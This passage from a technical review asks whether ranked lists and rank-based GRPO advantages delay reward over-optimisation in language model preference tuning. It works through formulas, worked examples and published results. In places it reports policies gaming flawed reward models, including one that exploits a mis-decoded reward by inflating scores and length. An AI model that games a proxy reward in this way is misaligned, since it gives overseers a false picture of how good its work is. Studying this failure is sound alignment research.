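The general count comes from the formulas, not from an experiment. If a prompt has V possible responses, the policy has V − 1 degrees of freedom, because its probabilities must add up to 1. A loss that depends only on differences can fix at most K − 1 of these by ranking K responses, which leaves V − K free. One of these is the common level of the ranked responses. The other V − K − 1 determine how the remaining probability is divided among the unranked responses. *C2-DPO* (2025) makes the same point about pairs, where one constraint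 must determine two probabilities.

A longer list constrains the policy more. Ranking eight responses together fixes seven gaps between them and leaves one common level free. Splitting the same eight into four separate pairs fixes four gaps and leaves four levels free, one for each pair. But training on all 28 pairs from the full ranking fixes no more than the list does, since the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. The advantage comes from connected comparisons, which pairwise DPO can also use.

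The common level can fall without limit, but it cannot rise indefinitely because the ranked responses' total probability cannot exceed 1. Chen and colleagues prove that InfoNCA recovers the ideal policy, assuming unlimited model capacity and an average over lists drawn from everything the reference policy can write. If the lists cover every response, the responses' probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes the level. A real dataset has only a handful of responses per prompt, so nothing in the loss fixes the level.

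NCA fixes it by judging responses one at a time:

L = −Σ_i [ p_i log σ(s_i) + (1/K) log σ(−s_i) ].

The first term raises each score in proportion to its soft label, and the second lowers every score equally. They balance at s_i = log(K p_i), which gives 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31 on the bread list. The gaps between scores are the same as under InfoNCA. The best response has a soft label of at least 1/K, so its optimal score is never negative and its probability does not fall below the reference level. LAIR's optimum also raises the best response unless all the labels are equal.

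As with Guo and colleagues' method, probability can still move from one unranked response to another.

### From the formula to a trained policy

Whether a loss has a finite or an infinite optimum makes little difference until training approaches the finite one. At the β = 0.05 that Liu and colleagues used, an implicit-reward gap of 1 requires the log ratios of two responses to differ by 20 nats, so if a softmax loss has its optimum at that gap, a short run may end well before the policy reaches it. Until then, softmax and Plackett–Luce both widen the gaps. The weights they put on different positions, however, affect training from the first step.

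A network cannot adjust the probability of each response separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses and a policy that has only one adjustable parameter. Depending on how often each pair appears in the data, DPO can lower the probability of the best response and raise that of the second best. A complete ranking contains every pair, so it removes the imbalance between pairs, but the policy still has only one adjustable parameter.

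The bread prompt shows how a complete ranking can still go wrong. Answers A and C are short, and B is long. Suppose the policy can change only its tendency to write long answers, and each unit of change raises B's score by 1 and lowers A's and C's by 1. The net push towards length is the push on B minus the pushes on A and C. The pushes below assume equal scores and LambdaLoss positions that start in the order A, B, C.

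| Loss | A | B | C | Net push towards length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 | +0.33 |
| DPO on all pairs | +1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| LambdaLoss | +0.36 | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.16 |
| Softmax or LAIR | +0.33 | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.18 |

Under Plackett–Luce, the policy learns to write longer answers even though the reader ranked a short one first, because avoiding C, the wrong answer, outweighs favouring A. The loss is lowest when A's score has fallen by 0.17. LambdaLoss and the softmax loss push towards shorter answers, which helps A. The LambdaLoss result depends on the starting order, however. If the positions start in the order C, B, A, its net push is 0.08 towards length. The example is too simple to show which loss works better in practice, but it shows that a full ranking can lower the best response's probability through a shared feature.

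The choice of responses also affects likelihood displacement. In the earlier example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". The word vectors were (1, 0) for "No", (1.2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". Suppose we add "Nope" at (1.1, 0.5) and train on the ranking "No" ≻ "Nope" ≻ "Never" with Plackett–Luce. The text vector initially moves in the direction (−0.15, −0.75), which is the sum of the ranked words' vectors weighted by their initial pushes. The score of "No" falls by 0.15 and that of "Yes" rises by 0.15, so adding a third denial has not prevented the displacement.

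Putting "Yes" in the list prevents it from gaining probability. For the ranking "No" ≻ "Never" ≻ "Yes", the direction is (1.70, 0.17), which raises "No" by 1.70 and lowers "Yes" by the same amount. "Never" initially rises more, by 2.21, so later steps would have to correct the order of the two denials. This list and the previous one both have three responses, but only this one includes the answer that would otherwise gain probability. A longer list is more likely to include such a response if its members vary, whereas eight versions of the same refusal may leave compliance unranked.

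Training experiments, mainly with pairs, have confirmed that the common level can fall. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found a clear decline in the total probability of the preferred and rejected responses during DPO training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the lost probability tends to flow to outputs that were already likely. For whole lists, Chen and colleagues found that the probability of preferred responses fell under InfoNCA, as it did under DPO, and rose under NCA. This result agrees with the derivation, but it does not show that fixing the level delays the decline in quality, because a policy can keep its preferred responses likely and still follow a flawed label too far.

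## Whether ranked lists delay the decline: the evidence

A direct test of whether ranked lists delay over-optimisation would be to tune one policy on pairs and another on longer lists, then plot true quality against KL divergence for both. The main results of the listwise experiments are win rates or task success for finished policies, so they are only indirect evidence of when the decline begins. There are theoretical reasons to expect longer lists to delay the decline, and others to expect them to bring it forward.

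### Reasons to expect a later onset

A ranking says more about the scores than a single comparison does. Suppose a labeller follows the Plackett–Luce model and ranks K responses of nearly equal quality. Fisher information measures how precisely such data determine the scores. Choosing the best of m responses contributes 1 − 1/m, so a pairwise comparison contributes 1/2. A full ranking is a choice among K responses, then among K − 1, and so on down to 2. It is therefore worth

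2 × [(1 − 1/K) + (1 − 1/(K − 1)) + … + (1 − 1/2)]

independent comparisons. This comes to 3.8 for four responses and 10.6 for eight. Those lists contain 6 and 28 pairs, so the pairs from one ranking partly repeat one another. Even so, ranking eight responses together gives 2.6 times as much information as splitting them into four separate pairs.

Most of this advantage disappears if the labeller names only the winner, which gives less information than two comparisons however long the list is. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves a related result for a learner that chooses which items to compare and tries to find a nearly best one. If the learner is told only the winner of each set, the number of queries it needs grows at the same rate for large sets as for pairs. It needs fewer queries if it is given a ranking of the top few items.

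Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study reward models fitted to ranked lists in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) report that Zhu and colleagues found that, with enough data, fitting the whole ranking is more efficient than splitting it into pairs and treating the pairs as independent. They also describe work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who show that longer rankings can improve efficiency if the learner selects informative items to rank. But Lee, Yi and Oh also found that splitting the same rankings into pairs could work better in practice and take less computation.

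More precise scores should leave fewer errors for the policy to exploit, but longer lists average out only independent errors. A labeller who always favours long answers will still favour them in a list of eight. The benefit may also be small. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the limit on useful optimisation depends on the logarithm of the number of distinct responses. Replacing pairs with lists of eight for the same prompts quadruples that number, which raises the recommended KL budget by at most log 4, or 1.4 nats.

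Longer lists also constrain the policy more, because they fix more score gaps and are more likely to include a bad response that would otherwise gain probability. Some loss functions partly offset this. For example, Diffusion LAIR (Wang, Ermon and colleagues) allows larger changes as the list grows unless the developer adjusts λ.

### Reasons to expect an earlier onset

Longer lists require finer distinctions. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses differ by 1.13 on average, while neighbours in a ranking of eight differ by an average of only 0.41. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model, with quality as the score, correctly orders two responses 76% of the time when they differ by 1.13 and 60% of the time when they differ by 0.41. A loss that treats the recorded order as certain trains the policy to separate responses that the labeller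 could barely tell apart. The same list also contains some easy comparisons, since its best and worst responses differ by 2.85 on average.

Selection is also stronger when a reward model picks the top response from a longer list. Suppose the reward model's errors are independent of response quality, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The average error of the top-ranked response is 0.40 in a list of two, 0.73 in a list of four and 1.01 in a list of eight. Its average quality rises by the same amounts, so this kind of noise causes no decline by itself. But if the reward model overvalues a feature such as length, a longer list is more likely to contain an extreme example for it to rank first.

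A best-of-K policy, which always returns the highest-scoring of K responses, diverges from the reference policy by at most 0.19 nats for K = 2, 0.64 for K = 4 and 1.20 for K = 8. These figures give a sense of scale, but they are only an analogy for offline training, where the reward model's selection labels the data and the policy learns from all K responses. The policy's divergence depends on the loss, β, the learning rate and the number of steps. It can far exceed 0.19 nats after training on pairs, or stay below 1.20 after training on lists of eight. It would closely match the best-of-K figures only if the policy learned just to imitate the top responses.

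### When preferences are nearly certain

Very strong preferences make the scores sensitive to errors. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines how much an error in one learned preference changes the others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B equal the log-odds that A beats C minus the log-odds that B beats C. When C is so bad that both A and B nearly always beat it, this is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers.

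In the paper's example, A beats C with probability 0.99 and B beats C with probability 0.98, so A should beat B with probability 0.67. If training instead puts A's chance of beating C at 0.9801, A and B become equal. If training puts it at 0.9999, A beats B with probability 0.995. (The paper prints 0.96 for the last figure, but its formula gives 0.995.) An error of about one percentage point in A's chance of beating C can therefore move A's chance of beating B from 0.67 to 0.5 or to nearly 1.

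Unlimited margins push a policy towards these extremes. A complete ranking should help, because it compares A with B directly instead of leaving the model to infer their order from C. According to Katkuri and colleagues, Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that the Plackett–Luce model is strictly less sensitive than Bradley–Terry. But that advantage cannot extend to every prediction, because for any given set of scores, both models give the same probability that one response beats another.

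### LiPO's comparison at eight responses

Liu and colleagues made the first broad comparison of listwise losses for language models in early 2024, using T5 models, which are small by 2026 standards. The main policy had 770 million parameters and generated eight responses to each prompt, which a larger reward model then labelled. The pairwise losses used every pair in each list, so both kinds of loss used the same responses.

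The table gives each policy's win rate against the reference responses in the datasets, first according to the reward model that supplied the labels and then according to PaLM 2 as an outside judge.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| SLiC, all pairs | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
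| DPO, all pairs | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LambdaLoss | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

Plackett–Luce did no better than pairwise DPO. LambdaLoss did best throughout, although its lead over DPO on summaries was within the margin of error when PaLM 2 was the judge. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak Plackett–Luce result to the fact that it ignores how much better one response is than another. When they weighted all pairs equally, regardless of quality or position, LambdaLoss became identical to DPO and lost its advantage.

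Human raters also preferred LambdaLoss. Shown one summary from each of three policies, they chose LambdaLoss 40% of the time, DPO 19% and Plackett–Luce 16%. For dialogue, they chose them 27%, 20% and 20% of the time. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the order was similar, but the PaLM 2 win rates were within two points of each other.

In another test, the labels came from human rankings of three responses. LambdaLoss won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference responses, DPO 25.5% and Plackett–Luce 23.5%. The test had only 155 prompts, so each method led the next by two or three prompts.

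Liu and colleagues also varied the list size on the summarisation task. Most loss functions performed better with lists of more than two responses, but only LambdaLoss kept improving reliably as the lists grew to eight.

These results cannot show when decline begins, because the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to the reward model. If true quality had peaked earlier, while the proxy reward was still rising, they would have missed the peak. The two judges gave very different win rates on dialogue (92.6% and 47.9% for LambdaLoss), but this gap does not show whether the policy's quality had begun to fall.

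### More responses or a listwise loss

Zhao and colleagues tested six losses at four list sizes. The reward model ArmoRM had scored eight responses to each prompt. For shorter lists, they kept the best and worst responses and drew any others at random. They trained a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters for one epoch. The table gives its win rates against the same model before preference tuning, as judged by a preference model that had not labelled the data.

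| Loss | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 6 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 60.8% | 63.3% | 63.0% | 63.8% |
| SLiC, all pairs | 63.4% | 63.8% | 63.6% | 62.7% |
| LambdaLoss | 60.9% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 62.3% |
| Plackett–Luce | 60.1% | 63.6% | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| ApproxNDCG | 59.7% | 59.7% | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| NeuralNDCG | 61.9% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 64.3% |

Plackett–Luce did best with four responses and NeuralNDCG with eight, but most of the differences beyond K = 4 are too small to interpret. With 1,968 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 1.1 points. Even at K = 2 (the first column), where DPO and Plackett–Luce are the same loss, their results differ by 0.6 points, more than the gap between Plackett–Luce at K = 4 and K = 8.

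Performance improved most clearly when lists grew from two responses to four under DPO and Plackett–Luce. Every list included the best and worst responses, so the extra ones added finer distinctions, which evidently did more good than harm here. But when Zhao and colleagues made NeuralNDCG follow the exact ranking measure more closely, performance tended to fall. They suggest that forcing similar good responses into a strict order can lower the probability of some of them, although the exact measure also provides less gradient to learn from.

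Lists helped a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model much more. With the best β for each method, GPT-4 preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 75% of the time after training on one pair per prompt. Using all pairs from eight responses raised this to 83%, as did Plackett–Luce. A pairwise loss comparing the best response with each of the other seven gave 87%, nearly matching the 88% from NeuralNDCG, the best listwise loss.

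Longer lists also required more data and computation. Training Mistral took about three and a half hours with one pair per prompt and about twelve hours with eight responses per prompt. The policies trained on eight responses wrote answers 24% to 55% longer than the untuned model's, while the policy trained on one pair wrote answers 6% longer. If GPT-4 favoured longer answers, part of the apparent improvement could be due to length.

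Sun and colleagues compared their listwise softmax loss with pairwise DPO on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, without varying the list size. Average accuracy was 1.0 to 4.8 points higher with the listwise loss across four models. On the smallest Llama model, lists ranked for a single quality such as honesty gave about 1.8 to 2.1 points of the 2.5-point gain, so mixing several qualities explains little of it. But benchmark accuracy does not measure how well people like a model's responses, and one score at the end of training cannot show a decline.

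### List size in simulated robot tasks

Katkuri and colleagues measured true quality directly, by whether a simulated robot arm completed its task. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked pictures of the robot's progress. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the robot against it, collecting new rankings during training. They compared pairs with lists of three, four and five pictures. For each list size, they fitted one reward model with Plackett–Luce and another by splitting the rankings into pairs.

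No list size was best on every task. With pairs, the robot succeeded 89% of the time at opening a drawer, 39% at closing a door and 38% at pressing a button. The best Plackett–Luce results were 86% on the drawer task with lists of four, 54% on the door task with lists of five, and 41% on the button task with lists of four. Each figure is an average over five random seeds, with standard errors as high as 20 points. Splitting the rankings into pairs gave similar results except on the button task with lists of five, where the success rate was 7%, compared with 26% for Plackett–Luce. That difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

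Each method made four requests for feedback per round, whatever the list size. Lists of five therefore supplied 20 pictures per round and pairs only eight, but the longer lists did not consistently improve success. When the researchers reduced the feedback to one list of three per round, success at opening the drawer averaged 49%, with individual runs between 0% and 85%. These results measure final success after a fixed amount of training, so they do not show whether longer lists changed when performance peaked.

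### Allowing for wrong rankings

If longer lists fail because their rankings contain more errors, allowing for those errors should make them more useful. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, tested such a correction in July 2026. They mix the Plackett–Luce loss for the observed ranking with the loss for the worst possible ranking:

(1 − ρ) L(observed ranking) + ρ L(worst ranking).

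The constant ρ sets how much the loss allows for error in the label. Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings, but finding the worst one doesn't require a search, because it always orders the responses from the policy's lowest current score to its highest.

The Plackett–Luce loss adds, at each choice, the logarithm of the sum of exp(s) over the responses still available. It then subtracts the sum of all the scores, which is the same for every ranking. Swapping two neighbours changes only the exp(s) sum taken after the first of them is removed. That sum is larger if the higher-scoring response remains, so putting the lower-scoring one first increases the loss. Repeating such swaps sorts the list in ascending order of score, so that order has the highest loss.

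For the bread ranking A ≻ B ≻ C with scores of (1, 0, −1), the ordinary loss is 0.72 and the worst-case loss, for C ≻ B ≻ A, is 3.72. With ρ = 0.05, the combined loss is 0.87. Spreading the scores further apart increases the worst-case loss, so Plackett–Luce now has a finite optimum, at which A leads B by about 2.3 and B leads C by about 3.0. The correction therefore limits the margins as well as allowing for errors, and the two effects cannot be separated in its results. Adding the same constant to every score still leaves the loss unchanged.

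Wu and colleagues first trained on fixed lists of four responses and deliberately damaged the labels. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to measure how well the policy's implicit rewards ordered new responses. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under ordinary Plackett–Luce, τ was 0.36 with clean labels. Swapping the two closest neighbours in every training list reduced it only to 0.32, but moving a worse response to the top of every list reduced it to 0.10. With ρ = 0.05, τ was 0.35 with clean labels, 0.33 with neighbours swapped and 0.15 with a worse response at the top.

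Misordering responses of nearly equal quality therefore did much less damage than ranking the wrong response first, which weakens the argument that fine distinctions make long lists harmful. However, the measure is limited because, in direct alignment, a policy's implicit rewards can order responses well even when the policy writes poor ones.

The researchers also ran an online version, in which the current policy generated the responses and a fixed reward model ranked them. The table shows how often that reward model ranked the tuned policy's response above the starting policy's, and how often GPT-4 ranked it above the response marked as preferred in the dataset. The corrected runs use the value of ρ that worked best for each model, 0.02 for the smaller and 0.05 for the larger.

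| Policy and list size | Reward model, no correction | GPT-4, no correction | Reward model, corrected | GPT-4, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, K = 2 | 61.7% | 7.8% | 62.9% | 10.2% |
| 0.6 billion, K = 4 | 61.7% | 5.9% | 64.1% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion, K = 2 | 67.2% | 25.0% | 69.5% | 27.7% |
| 8 billion, K = 4 | 65.6% | 23.8% | 71.9% | 28.9% |

Without the correction, training on lists of four responses worked no better than training on pairs. It raised the proxy reward but not the GPT-4 win rates, which before tuning were 5.9% for the smaller model and 24.6% for the larger. This could mean that training was near or past the point where decline begins, or simply that it had achieved little, and a single endpoint cannot distinguish the two. If ties are counted, GPT-4 judged both tuned models slightly better than before.

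Corrected lists of four did better than corrected pairs, but corrected pairs showed most of the same improvement. The larger model's GPT-4 win rate was 25.0% with uncorrected pairs, 27.7% with corrected pairs and 28.9% with corrected lists of four. The result also depended on the choice of ρ, and at ρ = 0.02 the larger model's win rate with lists of four was 24.2%, below the 25.0% for uncorrected pairs.

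### A rough curve from varying β

Zhao and colleagues come closer to tracing a curve, because they tested several values of β. Lowering β usually lets the policy move further from the reference policy, so if the win rate rises and then falls as β decreases, the fall may mark the onset of the decline. With the small Qwen2 model, they tried values from 0.5 down to 0.01. The policy trained on one pair per prompt did best at β = 0.1, as did nearly all the policies trained on eight responses. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the win rate by 5.2 points with one pair and 5.5 points with Plackett–Luce on eight responses, but only 2.6 points with DPO on all pairs. These results show no clear shift in the onset, though the β values are too widely spaced to reveal a small shift.

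The Mistral model gave a different picture. Each cell below gives the win rate according to the separate preference model, followed by GPT-4's.

| Training data and loss | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, DPO | 61.3%, 64.5% | 66.4%, 68.9% | 71.9%, 74.8% |
| Eight responses, best against the rest | 79.7%, 78.4% | 84.4%, 86.7% | 77.0%, 86.7% |
| Eight responses, DPO on all pairs | 79.2%, 77.7% | 85.3%, 82.8% | 72.7%, 82.4% |
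| Eight responses, NeuralNDCG | 83.1%, 81.1% | 85.0%, 87.5% | 73.2%, 84.5% |

Under the preference model's scoring, the policy trained on one pair was still improving at β = 0.01, while those trained on eight responses had dropped by 7 to 13 points from their peak. By this measure, the decline began earlier with longer lists. Under GPT-4's scoring, however, the drop was only 3 points for NeuralNDCG and almost zero for the two pairwise losses. The same β also does not guarantee the same amount of optimisation. The policies trained on eight responses may have moved much further from the reference than the one trained on a single pair, but the comparison does not include their KL divergences.

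ArmoRM, which had labelled the training data, also scored the policies trained on eight responses lower at β = 0.01 than at 0.05. With DPO on all pairs, for example, the win rate fell from 83.3% to 74.1%. A shift of probability towards unranked responses would fit the drop better than the policies simply learning to exploit ArmoRM's errors, because that would have kept ArmoRM's scores high. Even after the drop, all three judges gave the policies trained on eight responses higher win rates than the one trained on a single pair.

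## Using ranks instead of scores in group-based reinforcement learning

Listwise losses use fixed lists of responses, whereas in group-based reinforcement learning the policy generates several new responses to the same prompt at every training step, and the algorithm compares them. The best-known method of this kind, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), normally compares responses by their reward-model scores, but it can also use only their order. If over-optimisation comes partly from responses with inflated scores, ignoring the size of the scores might delay it.

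### From scores to advantages

For each prompt, GRPO samples K responses from the current policy and scores them with the reward model. It then turns each score r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, and advantages further from zero change the probabilities more. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory. A common variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

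Suppose four responses score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0. The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 2.08, so the advantages are about −0.63, −0.58, −0.53 and 1.73. If the first three scores are accurate but the fourth response's true quality is only 0.4, the correct advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The inflated score raises the mean so much that the update makes the third response less likely, although it is better than average. It also increases the standard deviation, so the update barely distinguishes the first three responses. Ono and colleagues' method corrects only errors in an advantage's sign, and they acknowledge the risk that a large error on one response can flip the signs of the others' advantages.

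Dividing by the standard deviation does limit the fourth response's own advantage. No standardised score in a group of K can exceed √(K − 1), which is 1.73 for four responses, so raising the inflated score from 5 to 500 would barely change that advantage. Under Dr. GRPO, the same change would raise it from 3.6 to about 375.

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, replace each score with

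(K − rank) / (K − 1),

where the best response has rank 1. The four responses now receive 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and standardising these values gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These match the correct advantages because the true qualities happen to be evenly spaced. They would be the same however inflated the fourth score was. The protection matters more in larger groups: among 16 responses, a single outlier's standardised score can reach 3.87, while the top rank always gets 1.63.

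Converting scores to ranks does not correct errors in their order. If the fourth response is really the worst of the group, it still receives 1.34, the strongest upward push. With the flawed bread proxy, for example, the long-winded response B would still rank first.

### Near-ties

Ranks also discard the information that two responses are almost equally good. Consider a second group with scores of 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504. Qu and colleagues show that the first gradient step on a group is a step towards a target distribution over the sampled responses, in which each response's share is proportional to exp(A_i). Before the step, each of the four responses has a share of 25%. To compare how strongly each method acts on the two groups, the table shows the advantages in each group and the target share of the top response.

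| Method | Scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5.0 | Top share | Scores 0.501 to 0.504 | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, mean subtracted | −1.30, −1.20, −1.10, 3.60 | 98% | −0.0015, −0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0015 | 25% |
| Scores, standardised | −0.63, −0.58, −0.53, 1.73 | 77% | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 61% |
| Ranks, mean subtracted | −0.50, −0.17, 0.17, 0.50 | 38% | −0.50, −0.17, 0.17, 0.50 | 38% |
| Ranks, standardised | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 61% | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 61% |

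On the near-tie, standardised scores and standardised ranks give identical advantages, and both turn score differences of 0.001 into a full-sized update. Skipping the division by the standard deviation solves this for scores but not for ranks, because neighbouring ranks always differ by 1/(K − 1).

This does the most harm when the reward model has a small but consistent bias. If a reward model for images always scores darker pictures 0.001 higher, training will reinforce the darkest of several equally good pictures most strongly every time.

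Dividing each reward by its standard deviation is useful when a developer adds several rewards together. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that the reward with the largest variance otherwise tends to dominate the advantage. With two uncorrelated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. Standardising the sum does not help, but standardising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

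They trained a Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred its translations to the untuned model's only 35.6% of the time. When the rewards were standardised separately, it preferred the tuned model's translations 68.8% of the time. Ordinary GRPO therefore made the policy worse than it was before tuning, and a simple change to the advantages prevented this. Ranking the responses separately under each reward would balance the rewards in a similar way, but it would also magnify small differences between nearly tied responses.

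### Ranks and win rates in training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also focus on near-ties in *Pref-GRPO*. When they tuned the image generator FLUX.1-dev using scores from a reward model called UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. With another reward model, HPSv2, the images became badly over-saturated from around step 160. The scores kept rising in both cases. The researchers attribute these failures to dividing by a small spread in scores, which turns trivial score differences into large advantages.

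To address this, Wang and colleagues have a model compare every pair of images in a group of eight. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of the other seven images that it beats. They argue that win rates are more spread out than scores, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences less. But they standardise the win rates too, which cancels the effect of the wider spread. If the comparisons are consistent and have no ties, the win rate is the same as the rank reward that Niu and colleagues use, and near-ties still receive full-sized advantages. Inconsistent comparisons can remove these advantages. In a group of three, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three have the same win rate and an advantage of zero.

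Both teams tested whether ranks help when the reward model stays the same. Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates and measured how well the generated images followed 600 detailed prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the images, and its judgements matched the majority of five human annotators in 83% of a sample of 400. Niu and colleagues converted the scores of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and URM, into ranks. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended writing, and a separate critic model graded the results.

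Each team also trained with a model that compares responses directly. For images, the model compared two responses at a time, and for writing it ranked four at a time.

| Task and reward model | Trained on scores | Trained on the same scores as ranks | Trained with a model that compares directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| Writing, Skywork | 72.9 | 73.6 | 81.3 |
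| Writing, URM | 73.1 | 74.7 | 81.3 |

Converting scores to ranks added between 0.7 and 1.6 points. Switching to a model that compares responses directly added another 5 to 8 points, so most of the improvement came from using a different judge with different training. Such a model may order responses more accurately, which would reduce the ordering errors that converting scores to ranks cannot fix.

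The image experiment gives some evidence that using ranks delays a decline in true quality. With the same reward model, images drifted towards darkness much less under win rates than under scores, and with the pairwise model they showed no such drift during prolonged training. However, Wang and colleagues did not plot true quality against the amount of optimisation. Their sample images and final scores show higher final quality and less visible damage, but do not locate a peak in quality.

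Automatic measures of image quality may also fail to detect the damage. The HPSv2-trained model followed prompts less well than the untuned model (58.8 against 61.3), yet its images scored higher on all three quality measures not used in training. Either those measures do not detect over-saturation or the researchers scored a checkpoint from before the collapse.

Win rates were fairly robust to random errors. Flipping 10% of the pairwise results lowered the prompt-following score from 69.5 to 67.9. The comparisons took longer than scoring, but the added time was moderate. Computing rewards took seven seconds per step instead of three for groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of five for groups of 16.

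On writing tasks, Niu and colleagues report that training was steadier and final quality slightly higher with ranks than with scores. They do not show when quality peaked with either one.

They also used ranks when training on mathematics problems, where a rule can check the answer. If all the responses to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Late in training, fewer than 40% of prompts gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. A ranking model can still order the responses in the other groups, but breaking ties this way carries the same danger of rewarding trivial differences. The researchers therefore kept a correct response's advantage from falling below −0.001 and a wrong one's from rising above 0.001. For an 8-billion-parameter model, final average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 62.9% with ordinary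 GRPO, 64.1% with ranks alone and 65.9% when ranks adjusted a reward for correctness.

### Weighting responses by reliability

Ranking treats every score as equally reliable. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second assessment of each response to estimate which scores are unreliable. It lowers a response's weight if the training score is much higher than the second score. In the paper's medical experiment, responses keep full weight while the gap is below about 0.16. The weight falls to 0.49 at a gap of 0.2 and to 0.07 at 0.3.

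Tian and colleagues apply the weights before computing the group's centre, so that a score with a low weight has little effect on the other responses' advantages. Suppose three responses score 0 and a fourth has a large, unsupported score with a weight of 0.01. If we standardise first and then multiply by the weights, the fourth response's advantage falls from 1.73 to 0.017, but the other three keep advantages of −0.58. The update still pushes them down because of a score we have decided to ignore. Tian and colleagues prove that if the weights are applied first and the fit is exact, the fourth response's advantage is at most 0.01 and each of the others is at most 0.0033 in size.

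If four responses score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0, giving the last one a weight of 0.01 lowers the weighted mean from 1.4 to 0.22. The third response is now above the mean, so the update correctly makes it more likely. STAR-GRPO replaces the weighted mean with an estimate that is also less sensitive to outliers.

The method also addresses two problems that ranks leave unsolved. It multiplies each group's advantages by the group's average weight, so a group in which every score is doubtful has less influence. It also divides advantages by one measure of spread for the whole batch instead of each group's own spread, which is tiny when the group's scores are nearly tied. The advantages in a nearly tied group should therefore stay small when other groups in the batch vary more.

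Reliability weights can correct an error in the ranking, provided the second assessment does not share it. If both scores are too high by the same amount, the error cancels out of their difference, and Tian and colleagues prove that no test based on that difference can detect it better than chance.

The researchers tested the method in September 2026 by tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training score by checking each response against a list of criteria, and a Gemini model gave a second score without the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results independently.

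| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Criteria credited in training but not by the independent judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR-GRPO had a lower proxy reward than GRPO but higher quality, so its advantage did not come from optimising the proxy harder. But the table compares the methods at only one late checkpoint. The results could look the same if GRPO had already passed its peak and STAR-GRPO had moved more slowly along a similar curve. They therefore show that STAR-GRPO had higher quality late in training, but not that its peak was later or higher. STAR-GRPO also used a second model's judgement, and part of the gain may come from that extra information.

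A second experiment provides less evidence about reliability weights because the two methods trained on different scores. The researchers fed the policy's raw token IDs to a reward model with a different vocabulary, which let the policy earn high scores for text that would not have earned them if decoded properly. GRPO trained on the exploitable score, which rose from −1.9 to 9.6 while responses grew to the length limit. STAR-GRPO trained on the properly decoded score, so it would have avoided much of the problem even without the weights, and its average weight never fell below 0.98.

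### Discounting uncertain signs

Ono and colleagues give less weight to responses whose advantage might have the wrong sign. Their method, published in April 2026, builds on Dr. GRPO and needs no second assessment.

A reward model usually computes its score as w · h + b, where h is a vector of features describing the response, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. If h̄ is the group's average feature vector, a response's advantage is w · (h − h̄). Changing w by a vector δ changes the advantage by δ · (h − h̄), which is at most ‖δ‖ × ‖h − h̄‖ in size. The smallest change in w that can reverse the sign therefore has length

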